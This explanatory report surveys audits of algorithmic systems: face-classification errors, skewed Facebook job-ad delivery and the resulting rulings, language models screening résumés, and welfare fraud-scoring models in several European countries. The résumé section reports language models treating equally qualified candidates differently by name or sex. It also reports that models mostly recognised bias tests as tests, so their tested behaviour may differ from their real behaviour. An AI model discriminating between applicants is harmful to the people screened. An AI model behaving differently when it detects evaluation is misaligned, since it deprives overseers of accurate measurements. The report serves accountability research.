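The best-known advocacy audit, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested software that labels faces in photographs "male" or "female". The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold its software as Face++.

Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard image collection and 86.2% of another, so a product could fail on darker-skinned women and still get a good overall score. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a more balanced set from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They classified each person's skin type on a scale that dermatologists use, then grouped the results into "darker" and "lighter". Darker-skinned people made up 46% of the set and women 45%.

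The products' overall error rates were between 6% and 12%, but the rates for the four subgroups were much further apart.

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women, so comparing women with men, or darker with lighter faces, would have understated the problem. The audit measured accuracy, but it did not show that anyone had lost a job or a benefit because of these errors.

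Buolamwini and Gebru borrowed their disclosure method from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually warn the company before they tell the public. They sent the companies a version of the paper without company names in December 2017, and the results became public with the names included in February 2018.

### What the companies did next

In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini tested the three products again, together with two that the original audit had not covered, from Amazon and a small company called Kairos. They published the comparison in 2019. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women:

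| Product | Named in the first audit | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. Their overall error rates had also fallen, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so they had not improved results for darker-skinned women by worsening results for everyone else.

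The table can't isolate the effect of naming companies, because nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and they might have improved just as quickly from a worse starting point. Raji and Buolamwini also chose Kairos partly because it had publicly engaged with Gender Shades, so it is a poor example of a company the audit had not influenced. Better evidence of the audit's influence comes from IBM and Microsoft, which both referred to it explicitly when they announced their updates.

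Error rates can also depend heavily on how errors are counted. IBM tested its new version on its own replica of the image set and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, counting only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini had found an error rate of 17%.

The improvement was also narrow. Raji and Buolamwini warned that the companies might have tuned their products to this particular set of images, and labelling gender more accurately does not guarantee recognising individuals more accurately. NIST examined 189 facial-recognition algorithms in 2019 and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Collecting better data also raised a problem of consent, because IBM responded to the audit by building a more diverse collection of faces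 from photographs on Flickr, whose users had not agreed to this use.

In June 2020, during the protests for racial equality in the United States, IBM left the facial-recognition market and shut down its product. Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to US police until there was a federal law. The audit had helped campaigners make their case, but the timing suggests that the protests finally prompted the companies to act. The error rates from 2017 and 2018 do not measure the accuracy of current software.

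### Who sees a job advertisement

Outside tests of Facebook's job advertisements have gone further, from academic experiments to rulings by public bodies. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, such as all adults in North Carolina, and the platform then decides which of those people see the ad. Whenever it can show someone an ad, it runs an automatic auction that takes into account how much each advertiser will pay and how relevant it predicts each ad will be to that person.

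Early criticism of Facebook's ads concerned the advertisers' choices. In 2016 ProPublica bought housing ads that excluded users by "ethnic affinity", and Facebook later agreed in a settlement to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age or sex. This restriction doesn't help if Facebook's own choices about who sees an ad are skewed.

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on ads to test whether Facebook's ad delivery skews who sees them. They advertised eleven kinds of job at the same time, targeting the same audience and using the same bidding strategy. Facebook reports the sex of the people who see an ad but not their race, so they used North Carolina voter records to estimate it. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashier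 jobs reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black.

Because the job ads ran at the same time, they all faced the same competition from other advertisers, so competition could not explain the differences between their audiences. Other advertisers may pay more to reach women, and an advertiser with a small budget will then reach mostly men, even on a neutral platform. Ali and colleagues did find this effect. The audience for one ad was more than 55% male on a very low budget and less than 45% male on a high one.

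In another experiment, Ali and colleagues tested whether the skew merely reflected how users had responded to each ad. They made stereotypically male and female images 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. The platform still delivered the ads to different proportions of men and women. Users could not have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so the software must have been classifying the images automatically.

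US law allows employers to select for genuine qualifications, so a platform might defend showing lumber jobs to men by saying that more men are qualified for them. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) designed a test to account for differences in qualifications. They advertised pairs of similar jobs at companies that employed different proportions of men and women. Delivering pizza for Domino's takes much the same skills as delivering groceries for Instacart, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men and more than half of Instacart's were women. They also paired software engineering jobs at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales jobs at a car dealer and a jeweller.

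Each pair of job ads ran three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn. On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a statistically significant skew that matched the existing workforces. On LinkedIn, only one comparison showed a statistically significant skew, and that one was barely significant and in the opposite direction from the one expected. The LinkedIn results make it hard to argue that advertising jobs online inevitably produces the skew seen on Facebook.

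Imana and colleagues also considered whether the advertiser was responsible for the skew. They had first asked the platforms to find people likely to respond to the ad, which could favour whichever sex was more likely to click on it. When they instead asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible, the skew shrank but remained significant in at least two of the three runs for each type of job.

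### From tests to rulings in Europe

European groups ran similar tests with simpler controls. For *Automated discrimination*, the Berlin-based group AlgorithmWatch advertised six real jobs on Facebook and Google in five European countries, targeting the ads only by location. The campaign group Global Witness ran much the same test on Facebook in Britain. It found that men were 96% of the people who saw an ad for mechanics and 75% of those who saw one for pilots, while women were 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses. It asked Britain's equality commission and data-protection regulator to investigate.

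Global Witness then extended the test to five more countries. In 2023, it and national women's rights groups took the Dutch and French results to the equality bodies in those countries. In the Dutch test, according to the Curaçao Chronicle, Global Witness posted nine gender-neutral ads for real jobs and asked Facebook to show them to any adult in the country. Ekklesia reported that women made up 97% of those who saw the receptionist ad and men 79% of those who saw the chef ad.

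These tests do not rule out differences in qualifications as carefully as Imana, Korolova and Heidemann did. Under European discrimination law they may not need to, because a presumption of discrimination is enough to shift the burden of proof to the company, which has the data that outsiders lack.

On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta, Facebook's owner, had indirectly discriminated by sex in showing job ads to Dutch users. The complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, summarise the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. The Institute held that showing people job ads is a service, so equal-treatment law applies to it. It also found that Global Witness's research was enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta had failed to rebut.

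The Institute also held that Meta had a duty to monitor its advertising algorithm for stereotyping and to act against it, and that Meta had not shown it had done so. Ignorance is therefore a poor defence, because a company that had never measured the skew in its own ads would have no evidence to give the Institute.

According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, Meta acknowledged that its algorithm could use data on sex, but did not refute the claim that this could promote stereotyping. Meta said publicly in its defence that it does not let advertisers target job ads by sex. That does not answer the complaint, because Global Witness had not targeted its ads by sex.

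France's equality body, the Defender of Rights, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found indirect discrimination based on sex, recommended that Meta make its job ads non-discriminatory, and gave the company three months to report what it had done, according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. A Meta spokesperson said in November, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options." It is unclear whether Meta has since reported any measures to the Defender of Rights or changed how it delivers job ads in either country.

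The French body made recommendations, and the Dutch Institute's opinions are not legally binding. But both bodies turned an advocacy group's tests into official findings that a company broke the law, whereas Gender Shades led to no such findings. CNN had publicised the Dutch results in 2023, and its journalist Carlotta Dotto reported that activists saw the ruling as a crucial step towards holding technology companies accountable for how they design their platforms.

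The AI Act may eventually apply as well, because its list of high-risk uses includes software that targets job advertisements. Meta could argue that its delivery system is a general one that also delivers ads for shoes and holidays, but Meta weakens that argument by already asking advertisers to label job ads and applying special rules to them.

### The American remedy and its auditors

Similar complaints about housing ads in the United States led to a settlement with the Justice Department in 2022, and Meta did change its delivery system there. It introduced what it calls the Variance Reduction System for housing ads and voluntarily extended it to job and credit ads. In December 2022, the association Real Women in Trucking (2022) asked the EEOC to investigate Meta for discriminating by sex and age in delivering job ads. The outcome of the charge is unclear.

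The system compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it. If women would account for half of the eligible audience's views but account for 60% of an ad's actual views, the "variance" is 10 percentage points, and the software adjusts the advertiser's bids to reduce it. The settlement required variance by sex to be 10 points or less for 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views. For estimated race, the target was 81%.

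In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's system for mitigating discrimination in ad delivery by running pairs of identical ads, one with the system and one without it. The system reduced variance, as promised, but ads run with it reached fewer people for the same money, and nobody told advertisers about the extra cost.

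Imana, Shen and colleagues point out several weaknesses in the settlement's measure. It counts views, not people, so showing an ad to the same woman five times counts the same as showing it to five women. It gives an ad with a thousand views the same weight as one with a million, so Meta could in principle meet the target without changing how it delivers its largest advertisers' ads. Meta can also meet the target by showing an ad to fewer men, without showing it to more women. Their alternative, which they call budget-splitting, reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.

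The settlement also provided for an official reviewer, which Meta proposed and pays, subject to the Justice Department's consent. The reviewer recalculates the results from totals Meta supplies. It has no access to Meta's internal data, receives no information about costs and runs no test ads. University researchers with an ordinary advertiser's account could therefore discover something the reviewer could not.

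### Language models that read résumés

Employers can now ask a language model to screen applications, and such models are easy to test with matched résumés. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the largest such comparison across models. They took about 6,000 real postings for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of fictitious candidates for each, giving 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers asked each of 14 models to say "yes" or "no" to giving each candidate a phone interview.

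OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, chose only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap of 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. Later models showed either no significant gap or one in favour of Black-named candidates.

| Model | Release | White callback rate minus Black callback rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 points |
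| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 points (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 points (not significant) |

Gao and colleagues cite a field experiment in which large US employers favoured white-named applicants by 1.6 points, so the oldest model was about as biased as human recruiters. The results for sex followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the other twelve models tested favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points.

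The sample is large enough to detect small gaps, but the evidence for a reversal over time is weaker because only one model represents the period before 2024. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods overcorrected for bias and then became more accurate, which is plausible, but their test can't confirm it. A preference for Black-named or female candidates is not harmless, since it also treats equally qualified people differently.

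Another recent test found a sex bias in the opposite direction. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five models 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions that differed in apparent sex and ethnic group, and asked the models to estimate a salary. On average, every model estimated salaries 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. Much of the gap came from the adjectives in the résumés, which also differed by sex, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the descriptions were the same, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in only some models. These findings need not conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, because a model could select slightly more women for interviews and still estimate lower salaries for them.

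Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, are more sceptical of such tests. They sent five newer models 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and medical emergencies, changing only the names. None of the 36 comparisons they had planned in advance showed a significant difference between groups after they corrected for the number of comparisons. To check that they could detect bias, they added artificial gaps between groups to some of the data. They reliably detected the larger gaps but not the smallest, so they could have missed a small bias.

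Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the models could usually tell when they were being tested. When asked to rank four applications that were identical except for the names, a model gave all four the same rank. Asked afterwards what the request had been for, models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The figure fell to 2% when the researchers varied the quality of the applications to hide the comparison. An obvious test may therefore reveal little about how a model treats real applicants, whose applications differ in more than their names.

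The models favoured whichever candidate was listed first. This effect was about twice as large as the biggest demographic effect in the same rankings, though the difference between the two could have been due to chance. In a side experiment, Black-named applicants seemed to score much lower until Vohra and Ravikiran noticed that the two groups had been given different applications. The gap disappeared when they compared matching applications.

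### What outsiders cannot see

A test from outside shows a system's outputs for the inputs the auditors chose. Without access to the code, auditors can only guess at the rules that produced those outputs. Ali and colleagues could establish that Facebook's software classified images automatically, but not how it did so or what training data it had used. IBM and Microsoft implied that more diverse training data had improved their systems' gender labels, but nobody outside the companies could check this.

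The auditors' inputs may also differ from what the system handles in daily use. Ali and colleagues warn that their results describe their own ads for lumberjacks, which may not be typical. Official portraits of politicians are easier to analyse than the blurred video on which the police might use the same software. A language model that answers "yes" or "no" to a bare résumé is only one component of a commercial hiring product, which may add its own instructions, filters and human reviewers. Gao and colleagues tested models, so their figures do not show how many real applicants any employer wrongly rejected.

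Finding the cause of a gap is harder still. Facebook's job ads might reach mostly men because of what users clicked on in the past, what other advertisers bid, or how the software interpreted a picture. A good test design can rule out some of these explanations, as the simultaneous and paired ads did, but it rarely leaves just one. The remaining uncertainty matters more for an engineer who has to fix the system than for a ruling like the Dutch one, which required only a presumption of discrimination.

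A finding of little or no bias has to be read with the same care. In February 2021, LinkedIn showed ads for three kinds of job with almost no skew by sex, but this doesn't rule out bias for other jobs, other traits or later years.

### Obstacles to testing

Many systems cannot be tested from the outside. Anyone with a credit card can test Facebook's ad system by buying an ad, but the claimants' association cannot submit trial cases to the software that produces the city's benefits score. It would have to file fictitious claims, which would be fraud. The same is true of much of the software that public authorities use to decide whom to investigate.

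Even when outsiders can access a system, the company's terms of service may forbid methods they need to test it, such as creating fictitious users. Raji and Buolamwini warn that auditors in the United States also risk breaching the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to test job sites with invented profiles, and a federal court held that breaking the sites' terms in this way would not be a crime under the Act. A company can still close researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract.

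Some auditors avoid the problem by behaving like genuine customers. The Gender Shades team used the face-analysis products as a software developer would, and Ali and colleagues paid for ads that led to real job listings. This keeps auditors within the rules but limits them to the information that customers get. LinkedIn did not report the sex of an ad's viewers, so Imana, Korolova and Heidemann had to infer it from the viewers' counties. In the runs for which the researchers give figures, LinkedIn withheld the county for 31% to 44% of views.

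A company can also release a new version within weeks of an audit, as IBM did, so the published figures describe software it no longer sells. If the new version fixes the problem, the audit has succeeded, but otherwise the auditors have to start again, usually at their own expense.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann propose that platforms publish more statistics on who sees which ads, adding a little random noise to protect individual users. They also discuss cooperative audits, in which a company gives auditors special access under rules that protect the auditors' independence. These audits could answer questions that outsiders cannot answer alone, including what caused a gap, but a company that knows about an audit can prepare for it.

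Auditors need more than access. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) draws on the history of audits in other fields, where commissioned auditors have not always been independent. It argues that policymakers must design a system in which third parties can take part effectively, because general calls for audits may only produce more commissioned ones. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) similarly argues that EU oversight should go beyond the AI Act and include audits by researchers and civil society.

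The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms to study systemic risks, which could include discriminatory job ads on Facebook. It does not apply to companies that sell hiring or benefits software. For those products, the more promising route may be through equality bodies, which can request technical documentation under the AI Act. An outside test could give them a reason to do so.

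## Investigations that obtained code, data and documents

It is illegal to file fictitious claims to test how a city scores benefits claimants, but freedom-of-information laws give the public a right to documents that the city and other public bodies hold. The laws make exceptions for such things as privacy and law enforcement. Journalists and campaigners have used them to obtain parts of the software that welfare agencies use to choose people for fraud investigations.

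The four most important kinds of material are the code that trained the model, the finished model file, the data about people, and the outcomes of past investigations. Investigators can use the first three to work out how a model arrives at a score, but they need the outcomes to measure how often the model is wrong. None of the investigations of systems in regular use obtained all four.

### How journalists got Rotterdam's model

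The Dutch city of Rotterdam gave investigators the fullest access. Lighthouse Reports (2023), a non-profit investigative newsroom, made more than 100 requests across a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam handed over a working model. Lighthouse published the results with WIRED magazine in March 2023.

Getting the material took nearly two years. The city first sent the code that trained the model, a list of the model's variables and their relative importance, its own evaluations of the model's performance, and a handbook for its data scientists. After months of sometimes tense negotiation, it also released the model file.

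Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy. Instead, it sent a web file with charts showing how the values of each variable were distributed. When the reporters opened the file's source code, they found the real data behind the charts, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city later confirmed that this "should not have happened". Lighthouse Reports took advice from privacy experts and media lawyers, restricted access to the data and decided to delete them after publication.

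Feathers (2023) points out in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities are much less forthcoming. Even in the best case so far, the reporters got a crucial part of their evidence because of a clerical mistake.

### How the model scored people

Rotterdam built the model with the consultancy Accenture and used it from 2017 to 2021 to score about 30,000 people on welfare. Each year, the city typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 people with the highest scores. Some only had to send in documents such as bank statements. Investigators visited others at home, reportedly sifting through laundry and counting toothbrushes. Small errors could lead to benefit cuts or demands for large repayments.

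The model used 315 variables, including age, sex, neighbourhood, relationships and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. About 20 variables concerned language. The model combined 500 decision trees using gradient boosting, a technique that builds each new tree to correct the mistakes of the earlier ones. Each tree used up to nine questions about a person, such as "Is your gender female?", to assign a number. The software added up these numbers and scaled the total to a score between 0 and 1.

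The decision trees were trained on data about people the city had already investigated, and the label "fraud" covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate deception. About half of the people in the training data had this label, compared with about 21% of those the city had checked at random. The city had chosen many of the others because of anonymous tips or as part of themed investigations that could target, for example, all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

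The data included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative set of the same size would have had about 880. Yet age was by far the most important variable, and the model gave younger people higher scores, so it was probably relying on patterns from very few cases.

The city's own evaluation found the model 50% better at predicting fraud than random selection. If 21 of every 100 random checks find something, this suggests that about 32 of every 100 checks on people the model picked would too, and that about two-thirds of the people flagged would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who examined a chart of the model's performance for Lighthouse, gave a harsher assessment, calling it "essentially random guessing".

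### Which groups ranked higher

Lighthouse ran the model in two ways. First, it scored the people in the training data and compared how often members of each group ranked in the top tenth. This comparison shows who gets high scores but not why, since parents, for example, may also differ from other people in age or income.

For the second test, Lighthouse made two copies of the data, one listing everyone as a man and the other listing everyone as a woman, with all other details unchanged. Any difference between a person's two scores must come from how the model treats sex. The work was intricate because many variables depend on one another. For example, a person with two children must also count as a parent. The team found more than 130 such dependencies. It repeated the tests on artificial data designed to resemble the real data and mostly got similar results.

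| Group | People as they appear in the data | Only this trait changed |
|---|---|---|
| People who had not passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be flagged as those who had | More than 1.5 times as likely |
| Parents | 1.7 times their share of the data | 1.09 times, for parents of one child |
| Women | Slightly over-represented | 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as men |

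Most of the gap for parents comes from other traits that go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. Being female, by contrast, raises the score by itself, though women's other traits partly offset the effect. A court might well see this as direct discrimination, since the model used sex as an input and scored otherwise identical people differently because of it.

When Lighthouse changed all the variables about Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely as fluent speakers to be flagged. Language is an imperfect proxy for ethnic origin. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has concluded that selecting people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination by origin, and Rotterdam's Court of Audit had warned about the same variable.

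Lighthouse also found that disadvantages added up. When it compared a data set in which everyone was a migrant mother with one in which everyone was a single Dutch man, the model flagged the mothers more than five times as often. Some of these invented people may have combinations of traits that hardly exist in real life, so the figure describes how the model behaves, not how many migrant mothers the city investigated.

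Rotterdam withheld the fraud labels, which left the main gap in the evidence. Lighthouse could measure who got high scores, but could not calculate false positive rates or check whether some groups broke the rules more often. Lighthouse also tested only the last version of a model that the city retrained every year.

### Rotterdam's reply

The city accepted the overall findings, said its own tests had led to similar conclusions, and agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. It had changed the variables four times before abandoning the model in 2021.

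Rotterdam's code included a script for checking whether certain groups were over-represented among high scorers. The handbook for data scientists did not mention the script, and the city confirmed that nobody had used it. An inspector who found the script in the files might reasonably have assumed that the city ran it. Rotterdam did say that similar internal assessments had found bias that it could not eliminate.

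Rotterdam put the algorithm on hold in 2021. According to a WIRED article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, it did so because external, government-backed auditors had found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data risked biased results. The journalists in the Lighthouse investigation measured the bias and made it public, but some later accounts give them too much credit for ending the system. For example, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes write in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that Rotterdam discontinued the algorithm in 2023 after the investigation.

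### Sweden: data from the supervisor

In Sweden, Lighthouse and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* obtained data on outcomes but not the model. From October 2021 onwards, Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, refused every request for information about its risk-scoring, saying that disclosure would help fraudsters. It once refused to give the reporters information that it had already published in its annual reports.

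The reporters then found a 2018 report by the ISF, the body that supervises the agency. The ISF had concluded that one of the agency's models did not ensure equal treatment. They requested the data behind the report, and the ISF gave them the data set that the agency had refused to release.

The data covered a benefit for parents who stay home with a sick child. They contained 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of these, and the agency had selected the other 1,047 at random. Each record showed whether investigators had found a mistake, and separate versions of the data gave people's sex, income, education, country of birth and foreign background. Because the model did not choose the random cases, they show how common mistakes were in each group.

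Lighthouse Reports published its analysis in November 2024. In the table, each figure is the first group's rate divided by the second's.

| Groups compared | Selection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| Without and with a university degree | 3.3 | Over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below and above median income | 3.0 | Over 3 | 1.09 |

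The clearest finding is that the model selected women more often than men and was less precise for women, even though women in the random sample made no more mistakes than men. The agency therefore can't attribute the disparity to different base rates or defend it with a fairness measure that favours women.

Precision was higher for people with a foreign background, so the agency could argue that the model had better grounds for selecting them. Lighthouse also compared each group's share of the people selected with its share of the mistakes in the random sample. People with a foreign background were still over-represented, so their higher rate of mistakes does not fully explain the gap.

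These ratios compare small numbers. The model selected about 5,000 of roughly 978,000 applications, or 0.5%, so most innocent parents in every group were not investigated. The data were also seven years old at publication. Since Lighthouse had no access to the model or its variables, it could not explain why the gaps arose.

### An internal test that almost any model could pass

Lighthouse used another request to obtain the agency's own procedure for checking equal treatment. The procedure first compares a group's share of the people the model selects with its share of a random sample. A group fails if its share has doubled, halved or changed by more than 30 percentage points. The agency takes the second step only if a group fails the first. It compares the group's share of selected people with its share of correct selections, and the group fails if the two differ by more than 10 points.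 The agency's lawyers then decide whether the agency can use the model anyway.

Lighthouse applied this procedure to the 2017 data. Only the education comparison failed the first step, and it passed the second, so the agency could have kept the model without adjusting it.

The benefits score in the invented city would do even better. Group A makes up 50% of claimants and 67% of those flagged, a rise of 17 percentage points, so the score passes the first step. Group A also makes up 67% of the correct flags, so the score would pass the second step with a difference of zero. Yet the software wrongly flags 15% of innocent people in group A and 6.7% in group B. An agency could truthfully state that it follows a procedure for equal treatment, but the statement would be almost worthless as evidence that it treats the groups equally.

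The agency did not dispute the journalists' analysis. It argued that being wrongly selected does not disadvantage people, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. When the journalists asked why it had an equal-treatment procedure if selection did no harm, it said only that it had considered one "appropriate".

### How the Swedish model ended

On the day the investigation appeared, Amnesty International (2024) called for an immediate end to the system. Amnesty had reviewed the journalists' methodology beforehand, so its support is not a separate finding.

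The data-protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection in June 2025. Its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cited the Lighthouse article among its reasons. The agency replied on 5 September that it had stopped using the profile a little over a month earlier. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case on 18 November because the use it had meant to examine was over, without ruling on whether that use had been lawful.

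In Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, an agency spokesperson said it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the AI Act, and had no plans to resume using it because employers now supplied data on absences. This is decent evidence that the investigation had an effect, since it led to the inspection during which the agency withdrew the model. But by withdrawing it, the agency also avoided a ruling that could have bound it, and perhaps other agencies, in future.

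Försäkringskassan still uses risk profiles. *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete*, its March 2026 report to the government, describes them as an integrated part of its work. One current profile compares sickness benefit with employers' pay declarations to find periods when a person received both. This is much closer to checking facts than to predicting dishonesty from someone's background. The agency is also piloting a profile that combines risk models with network analysis to find the 8% who, by its estimate, account for 80% of deliberate wrongful payments. It says it assesses the risk of discrimination before using AI that could cause it, but the report contains no results for different groups.

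### Denmark: mostly documents

Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) covers Udbetaling Danmark (UDK), the authority that pays many Danish benefits. ATP, a pension company, runs much of UDK's work. In 2019 UDK reportedly had about 60 models for fraud detection and other purposes. Amnesty sent requests to UDK, the employment ministry, the data-protection authority and four municipalities, and proposed a joint audit with UDK's data scientists.

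UDK rejected the audit and refused to release any code or data on individuals. It did send redacted documents about four models:

- "Really Single" looks for unusual living arrangements among people who receive extra money because they are single.
- "Model Abroad" measures how strong a person's ties are to other countries, especially those outside the European Economic Area.
- "Fictitious employment" looks for sham jobs in claims for maternity benefit, and learned from only about 30 known cases.
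- "Unusual sickness absence" groups patterns of sick leave to find odd ones.

Really Single repeatedly splits the data by variables such as the size of the home to find people who are easy to separate from everyone else, rather than learning from known frauds. Amnesty argues that this method penalises anyone who lives differently from the majority. It cites a 2022 study in which 3% of older people in the Danish majority lived in extended families, compared with 22% of those from Turkey and 41% of those from Pakistan. Disability can also lead to unusual households. One man told Amnesty that his municipality had asked whether he and his wife of 46 years were separated, because she had moved into a nursing home.

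These figures do not show that the model flags minorities more often, although the concern is reasonable. UDK told Amnesty that it did not hold the demographic data needed to test this, and that it overwrote its lists of high-risk cases. The only performance figure it gave was that 54% of the Really Single cases opened in 2023 turned out to be legitimate. That is a precision of 46% for everyone together, which cannot be used to compare groups.

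The case against Model Abroad is stronger because the model uses citizenship as an input. According to the documents, UDK does not use the model's result directly to identify fraud, but to narrow the search and prioritize people with stronger ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. Amnesty calls this direct discrimination, but the redactions hide how much weight citizenship has in the model.

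UDK's officials described one fairness test. They try to catch roughly the same share of real fraud and error cases in every group. The invented city's software also passes this test, despite its unequal false positive rates. It is unclear how UDK compares groups if it lacks data on them.

UDK rejected the finding that discrimination was built into its models and stressed that a caseworker reviews every case. But people under investigation may not know that a model was involved. A standard letter from Copenhagen mentions a "registry comparison" and a need to examine someone's living conditions, but not an algorithm, so the recipient can correct facts about their household but is unlikely to question the software that selected them.

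### Is it social scoring?

Amnesty also argued that UDK's models may violate the AI Act's ban on social scoring, in force since February 2025. The ban covers systems that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate to the behaviour, or in a context unrelated to the one the data came from.

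In Amnesty's view, a score for likely fraud measures trustworthiness, the monthly runs evaluate people over time, and a fraud investigation is unfavourable treatment. UDK also draws on data about marriage, travel and citizenship that other parts of the state collected for other purposes. UDK answered that its checks have a clearly defined purpose, are proportionate and serve to pay benefits correctly. Amnesty complained that UDK supplied no detailed evidence for this and asked for a pause until it did.

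The dispute depends mostly on whether the data are relevant to the benefit. Marital status obviously matters for a payment to single people, but it is harder to see why citizenship should make someone a priority for investigation. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 make a similar distinction. One of their examples of banned social scoring is a welfare agency that predicts fraud from characteristics with no apparent connection to it, such as a spouse's nationality. On that reading, Model Abroad is more likely to count as banned social scoring than Really Single.

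If the models are not social scoring, Amnesty expects them to count as high-risk systems, which have until 2030 to comply. The classification therefore determines whether UDK must stop using them now or has years to meet the requirements. The Swedish agency's 2026 report also mentions the ban on social scoring as a limit on the data that may go into risk profiles.

### France: the formula without the outcomes

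In France, the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the source code of two older versions of the model that the family-benefits agency, CNAF, uses to score claimants. The group published its analysis in November 2023. Because the code contained the weight of each variable, the group could calculate how a change in someone's life would alter their score. Low income, unemployment and receipt of the minimum-income benefit all raised the score.

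Lighthouse Reports also investigated the French system and obtained code it could run, but no data on outcomes. Poorer claimants get higher scores under the formula, but nobody has published a measurement of how often the model wrongly flags them. CNAF confirmed to Lighthouse that it had never audited the model for bias. Reporting mistakes are not fraud, though supporters of the formula could argue, perhaps correctly, that people with unstable incomes make more of them because they have more changes to report. Fraud accounts for an estimated 0.39% of French benefit payments, according to a WIRED article on the Pulitzer Center's site.

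In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net, Amnesty and 13 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring. They argued that it breaches data-protection law and discriminates against claimants. It is unclear whether the court has ruled. A judgment could matter well beyond France, because it would test whether the formula alone can prove discrimination when the agency has never measured the results.

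### Measured disparities and inferred risks

Campaigners sometimes mention these four systems together as proven cases of discrimination, but the evidence differs a great deal.

| System | Material obtained | What investigators measured | What they had to infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | Code, model file, data on people without outcomes | Who gets high scores, and which traits raise them | How often each group was wrongly flagged |
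| Sweden | Outcomes of 6,129 investigations | Selection, wrongful flags and precision by group | Why the model treated groups differently |
| Denmark | Redacted documents on four models | No differences between groups | That unusual households and foreign ties lead to more flags for minorities |
| France | Code with the weights of variables | How circumstances change a score | How many people in each protected group are flagged, and how many wrongly |

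The Swedish data are the best evidence of unequal errors, although the reporters never saw the model. Outcome totals for each group are also the easiest of these materials to publish safely, because they reveal neither the formula nor anyone's identity.

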